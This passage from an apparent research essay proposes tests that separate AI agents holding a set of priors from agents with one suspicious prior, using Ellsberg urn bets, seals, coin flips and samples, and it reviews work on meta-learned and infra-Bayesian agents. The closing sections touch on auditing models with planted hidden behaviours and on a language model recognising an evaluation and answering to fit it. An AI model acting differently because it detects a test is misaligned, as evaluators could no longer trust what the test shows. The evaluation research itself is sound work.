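The updating rule can blur this pattern. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the priors that made the observed draws most probable. If it starts with priors that are each certain of one mix, from 40 to 60 red balls, only the one with 60 survives the ten draws. The agent then values red at $12 and black at $8, which adds up to $20, as it would under a single prior. A less strict rule might drop any prior that made the draws less than half as likely as the best one did. That leaves mixes from 49 to 60 red balls and prices of $9.80 for red and $8 for black. So if a discount disappears after a short sample, the agent may have started with a credal set and discarded most of it. A language model might also repeat the sample frequency and price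 the bets at $14 and $6, whatever it would have done without a sample.

New data can even widen the range of probabilities. Suppose that all of an agent's priors put red at 0.5, but some carry the weight of 100 earlier draws and others the weight of only two. At first the agent values both urns at $10. After seven reds in ten draws, its updated priors put red at between about 0.52 and 0.67, and its prices for red and black add up to about $17. A single suspicious prior could also produce a discount that appears only after the sample if, for example, the agent suspected that the seven reds were meant to lure it into a bad bet.

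## Testing the tests on agents whose training is known

Experiments with people cannot confirm that a test using a seal or a coin sorts them correctly, because nobody can check the result against what they really believe. An experimenter who trains a small AI agent from scratch can check the result, because they wrote the tasks it learned from and so know what kind of agent it should be.

### Why average reward leads to one prior

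The usual method is memory-based meta-learning. The experimenter writes a distribution of tasks and draws a new task for every episode. A neural network with memory acts without knowing which task it faces, and training adjusts its weights to raise its average reward. If p(θ) is the probability of task θ, and R(π, θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in that task, training pushes up

Σ p(θ) R(π, θ)

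This sum is also the policy's expected utility for an agent whose prior is p and whose utility is the reward. A network that reaches the maximum therefore acts as if it had a sharp prior, the training distribution. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out this account in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*.

Suppose that half of the unknown urns in training hold 20 red balls out of 100 and half hold 80, and the network cannot see which. A bet that pays $20 on red earns $10 on average, the same as it would with a known urn holding 50 red balls, so the network has no reason from training to prefer either urn. It should be neutral to ambiguity, and should take the unknown urn if the known one has only 49 winning balls. Rewarding it with the square root of its winnings would make it averse to risk but still neutral to ambiguity.

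*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) checked the theory on 14 tasks with known best policies. Ten were prediction tasks and four were bandits, in which the agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best policies. A comparison of internal states showed that the exact solutions could simulate the networks well. The networks simulated the exact solutions less reliably, probably because the networks stored details that don't matter, such as the order of heads and tails. Mikulik and colleagues warn that these results depend on the network being able to represent the best policy and on training converging to it, which may not happen in harder tasks.

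The same method can produce a suspicious agent. If someone rigs the draw against the network's bet in 20% of the training tasks with an unknown urn, the best policy values a bet on either colour at $8. We would know that this agent's caution came from one prior, because its training included real sabotage.

The theory is much less informative about tasks outside the training distribution. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives an extra error that grows with the distance between the training inputs and the new ones. So an agent can be nearly perfect on the urns it trained on but have no sensible policy for a new kind of urn, about which it has the least information.

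### Marbles the agent has never seen

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2022) wanted agents to recognise when they lack knowledge and act differently. They pointed out that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if the uncertainty were known, and they changed the experience that agents learn from to make them sensitive to ambiguity.

The researchers used an ensemble of 20 agents. Networks that have learned from the same tasks tend to agree about familiar inputs and differ about unfamiliar ones, so disagreement can signal novelty. Another network, the meta-policy, learned how to respond to novelty by training on blue marbles, which were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. The researchers then tested it on yellow marbles, which it had never seen. A meta-policy trained on blue marbles worth −1 has reason to avoid yellow ones, while one trained on blue marbles worth 2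 has reason to seek them out. The agents did become sensitive to ambiguity, and the experiments covered both urns and a grid world, where an agent moves from square to square.

The 20 networks look rather like a credal set, but the meta-policy does not have to value an option by the lowest of their estimates. It also trained on average reward, so it can learn how much a marble that looks new tends to be worth. An agent with one prior, under which unfamiliar marbles are usually worth minus one point, could make the same choices. The paper argues against explaining the behaviour by a pessimistic prior, but its argument rules out only a fixed one, not pessimism about whatever looks unfamiliar.

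These agents differ from a maxmin agent. If the blue marbles had been worth 2 instead of −1, the meta-policy would have learned to like disagreement, even though the ensemble could have disagreed just as much. Under the maxmin rule, adding a dissenting prior can never raise the value of a bet. So these agents behave as if they were averse to ambiguity, but their training gives no reason to think they hold a set of priors and guard against the worst of them.

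Used alone, the sealed-urn test would also misclassify this agent as a maxmin agent. The agent doesn't suspect anyone, so proof that nobody can tamper with the draw gives it no reason to change its price.

### Agents that store the set

Later researchers have built ambiguity attitudes into agents more directly. *Feeling Optimistic?* (2023) gave a planning program an adjustable attitude to ambiguity and tested it on a simulated boat with a broken rudder. Changing the setting changed how willing the program was to risk bad outcomes. A cautious setting could do much worse than a neutral one, and a slightly optimistic setting could do better.

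In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) went further and wrote an agent that explicitly stores a set of hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research, lets an agent leave some uncertainty without probabilities and choose the option with the best worst case. In one task, the first option paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always took the second, which guaranteed at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first had paid more often in the past, because an adversary might have been setting the odds. An agent with a uniform prior over the same ranges would also take the second option.

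Another of their experiments shows that a single problem can fail to distinguish an infra-Bayesian agent from a Bayesian one. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the first option also had some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while a Bayesian agent put it at 99%. When 99% of worlds really were risky, the two agents had identical results, with a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.60, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy. In that setting, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% of worlds to be risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.60, against 0.40 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

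The infra-Bayesian agent's code shows that it holds a set of priors, but nobody could infer this from those matching results. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such matches occur. They treat the choice of a prior as a game in which nature picks the worst one without seeing the agent's policy. With finitely many possible worlds and a fixed time limit, this game has a solution, so a best policy under the maxmin rule is also a best response to some single prior.

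But that prior depends on the problem. A prior over the urn's contents that justifies avoiding a bet on red will not justify avoiding a bet on black. A useful test must therefore check whether a single prior, including any beliefs about cheating, explains all the agent's choices across several problems.

### Two agents that pay $8

We need to compare two agents of known type, one suspicious and one maxmin, that give the same answers to Ellsberg's questions. The experiment below is a proposal. Aryal and colleagues came closest to it, but they ran no tests with urns, bonuses, seals or coins.

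Both agents would choose between $20 bets on simulated urns and either sure payments or bets on known urns, and their choices would reveal their prices. The first agent is a network with memory, trained on average reward. When an unknown urn is unsealed, there is a 20% chance that a saboteur turns the draw against the network's bet. Otherwise the draw is not rigged, and the share of red balls comes from Beta(5, 5), a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0.5.

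The second agent never encounters a saboteur and contains two networks that estimate what bets are worth. One trains on urns whose share of red balls is drawn from a Beta(4, 6) distribution, which averages 0.4. The other trains on urns drawn from a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which averages 0.6. They value a bet on red at $8 and $12. The agent averages the two values and subtracts an ambiguity penalty of half the gap between them, which gives $10 − $2 = $8. It also values a bet on black at $8. With only two networks, the result always equals the lower estimate, so the agent follows the maxmin rule over two priors that the experimenter can identify.

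Simply taking $2 of reward from an ordinary agent whenever it chose an unknown urn would produce an agent with one prior and a fixed fee, like the one that dislikes complicated bets.

| Test | Suspicious agent | Penalty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red or on black, no safeguards | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Same bets with a $22 prize | $8.80 | $8.80 |
| Sealed urn | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| Coin picks the colour, then an unsealed draw | $8.00 | $10.00 or $8.00 |
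| Coin picks the colour, then a sealed draw | $10.00 | $10.00 or $8.00 |
| Red and black prices added, after 7 reds in 10 draws | $16.00 | $18.00 |
| Red and black prices added, after 70 reds in 100 draws | $16.00 | $19.64 |

The bonus test should not distinguish these two agents, but it would still be worth running to identify any agents that only break ties or think one colour is rare.

The seal should separate their prices by $2, but only if the suspicious agent's training included sealed urns that nobody interfered with. Without that training, the agent might keep its price at $8 and be mistaken for a maxmin agent. The penalty agent should also train with seals, because an unfamiliar signal could make its two networks' outputs diverge and lower its price just because the signal is new.

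The penalty agent's price with the coin depends on when its program applies the penalty. If each network first values the whole plan, both give $10 and there is no gap to penalise. If the program waits until the coin has landed, the price is $8. So the experimenter needs both coin tests, and together they are enough. Only the suspicious agent's price rises when the experimenter adds the seal.

Showing the agents draws from the urn should also distinguish them, provided that the saboteur never tampers with the sample. After seven reds in ten draws, the penalty agent's networks put the probability of red at 0.55 and 0.65, so it prices red at $11 and black at $7. After 100 draws, its networks' estimates are almost the same, while the suspicious agent still takes 20% off both prices. The longer sample is safer because after ten draws the agents' combined prices for red and black differ by only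 $2, which a slightly undertrained network could hide.

Someone who does not know which agent is which should run the tests on many trained copies and report how often the tests identify the type correctly. The mix should include ambiguity-neutral agents, agents with a fixed prior or a fixed fee, and agents that have learned to avoid novelty, as in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. I expect the last group to cause the most mistakes.

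### From small agents to language models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran this kind of check on a language model, but for risk rather than ambiguity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investments with a set degree of risk aversion, and estimated that degree from menus it had not been trained on. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but intervals calculated from their standard errors contain neither. The estimates are still close enough to tell the two models apart easily. The check was lenient because the training and the estimate used the same utility formula, and the model answered with a single token and no reasoning.

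Researchers could check the urn tests by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the suspicious agent's choices and another on the maxmin agent's, using stories about parcel depots, and then testing both copies on urns. Safety researchers already evaluate their tools in a similar way. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on models with planted hidden behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found that the tools' usefulness varied with the bias. Among models with a planted gender bias, one tool revealed less of the bias in those that kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). An urn test might likewise detect a crudely suspicious model but miss a suspicious one that otherwise behaves normally.

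Fine-tuning adds a known type to a model whose earlier training is mostly unknown. Nobody specified a distribution of urns for that earlier training, and the model learned from text by people with many different beliefs. We therefore can't use the argument from average reward to determine which prior the model should have, or whether it has one. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) makes the general point that networks of this kind can learn to predict as Bayesians do, but whether they do depends on their training.

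The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that language models often start with biased expectations about coins but update roughly as Bayes's rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models follow the rule more closely.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. An agent with one coherent prior should not expect its own guesses to shift its probabilities in a predictable direction, but the model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. This drift counts against the idea that the model starts with one coherent prior, though it does not suggest a set of priors either. It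 also means a model's first price for an urn may differ from its tenth, even if it has learned nothing in between.

Unlike a small network, a language model may have been trained on text about Ellsberg and about how a maxmin agent is supposed to respond to a seal. A test that identifies every small agent correctly could therefore fail on a language model that recognises the test. The experimenter can measure this by training some copies of one language model to act on a set of priors and others to act on one suspicious prior, and giving half of the copies extra training documents that describe the sealed-urn test and its expected results. If the test identifies the two types less reliably among the copies given these documents, its results on a commercial model deserve less trust, because that model may have been trained on similar text.
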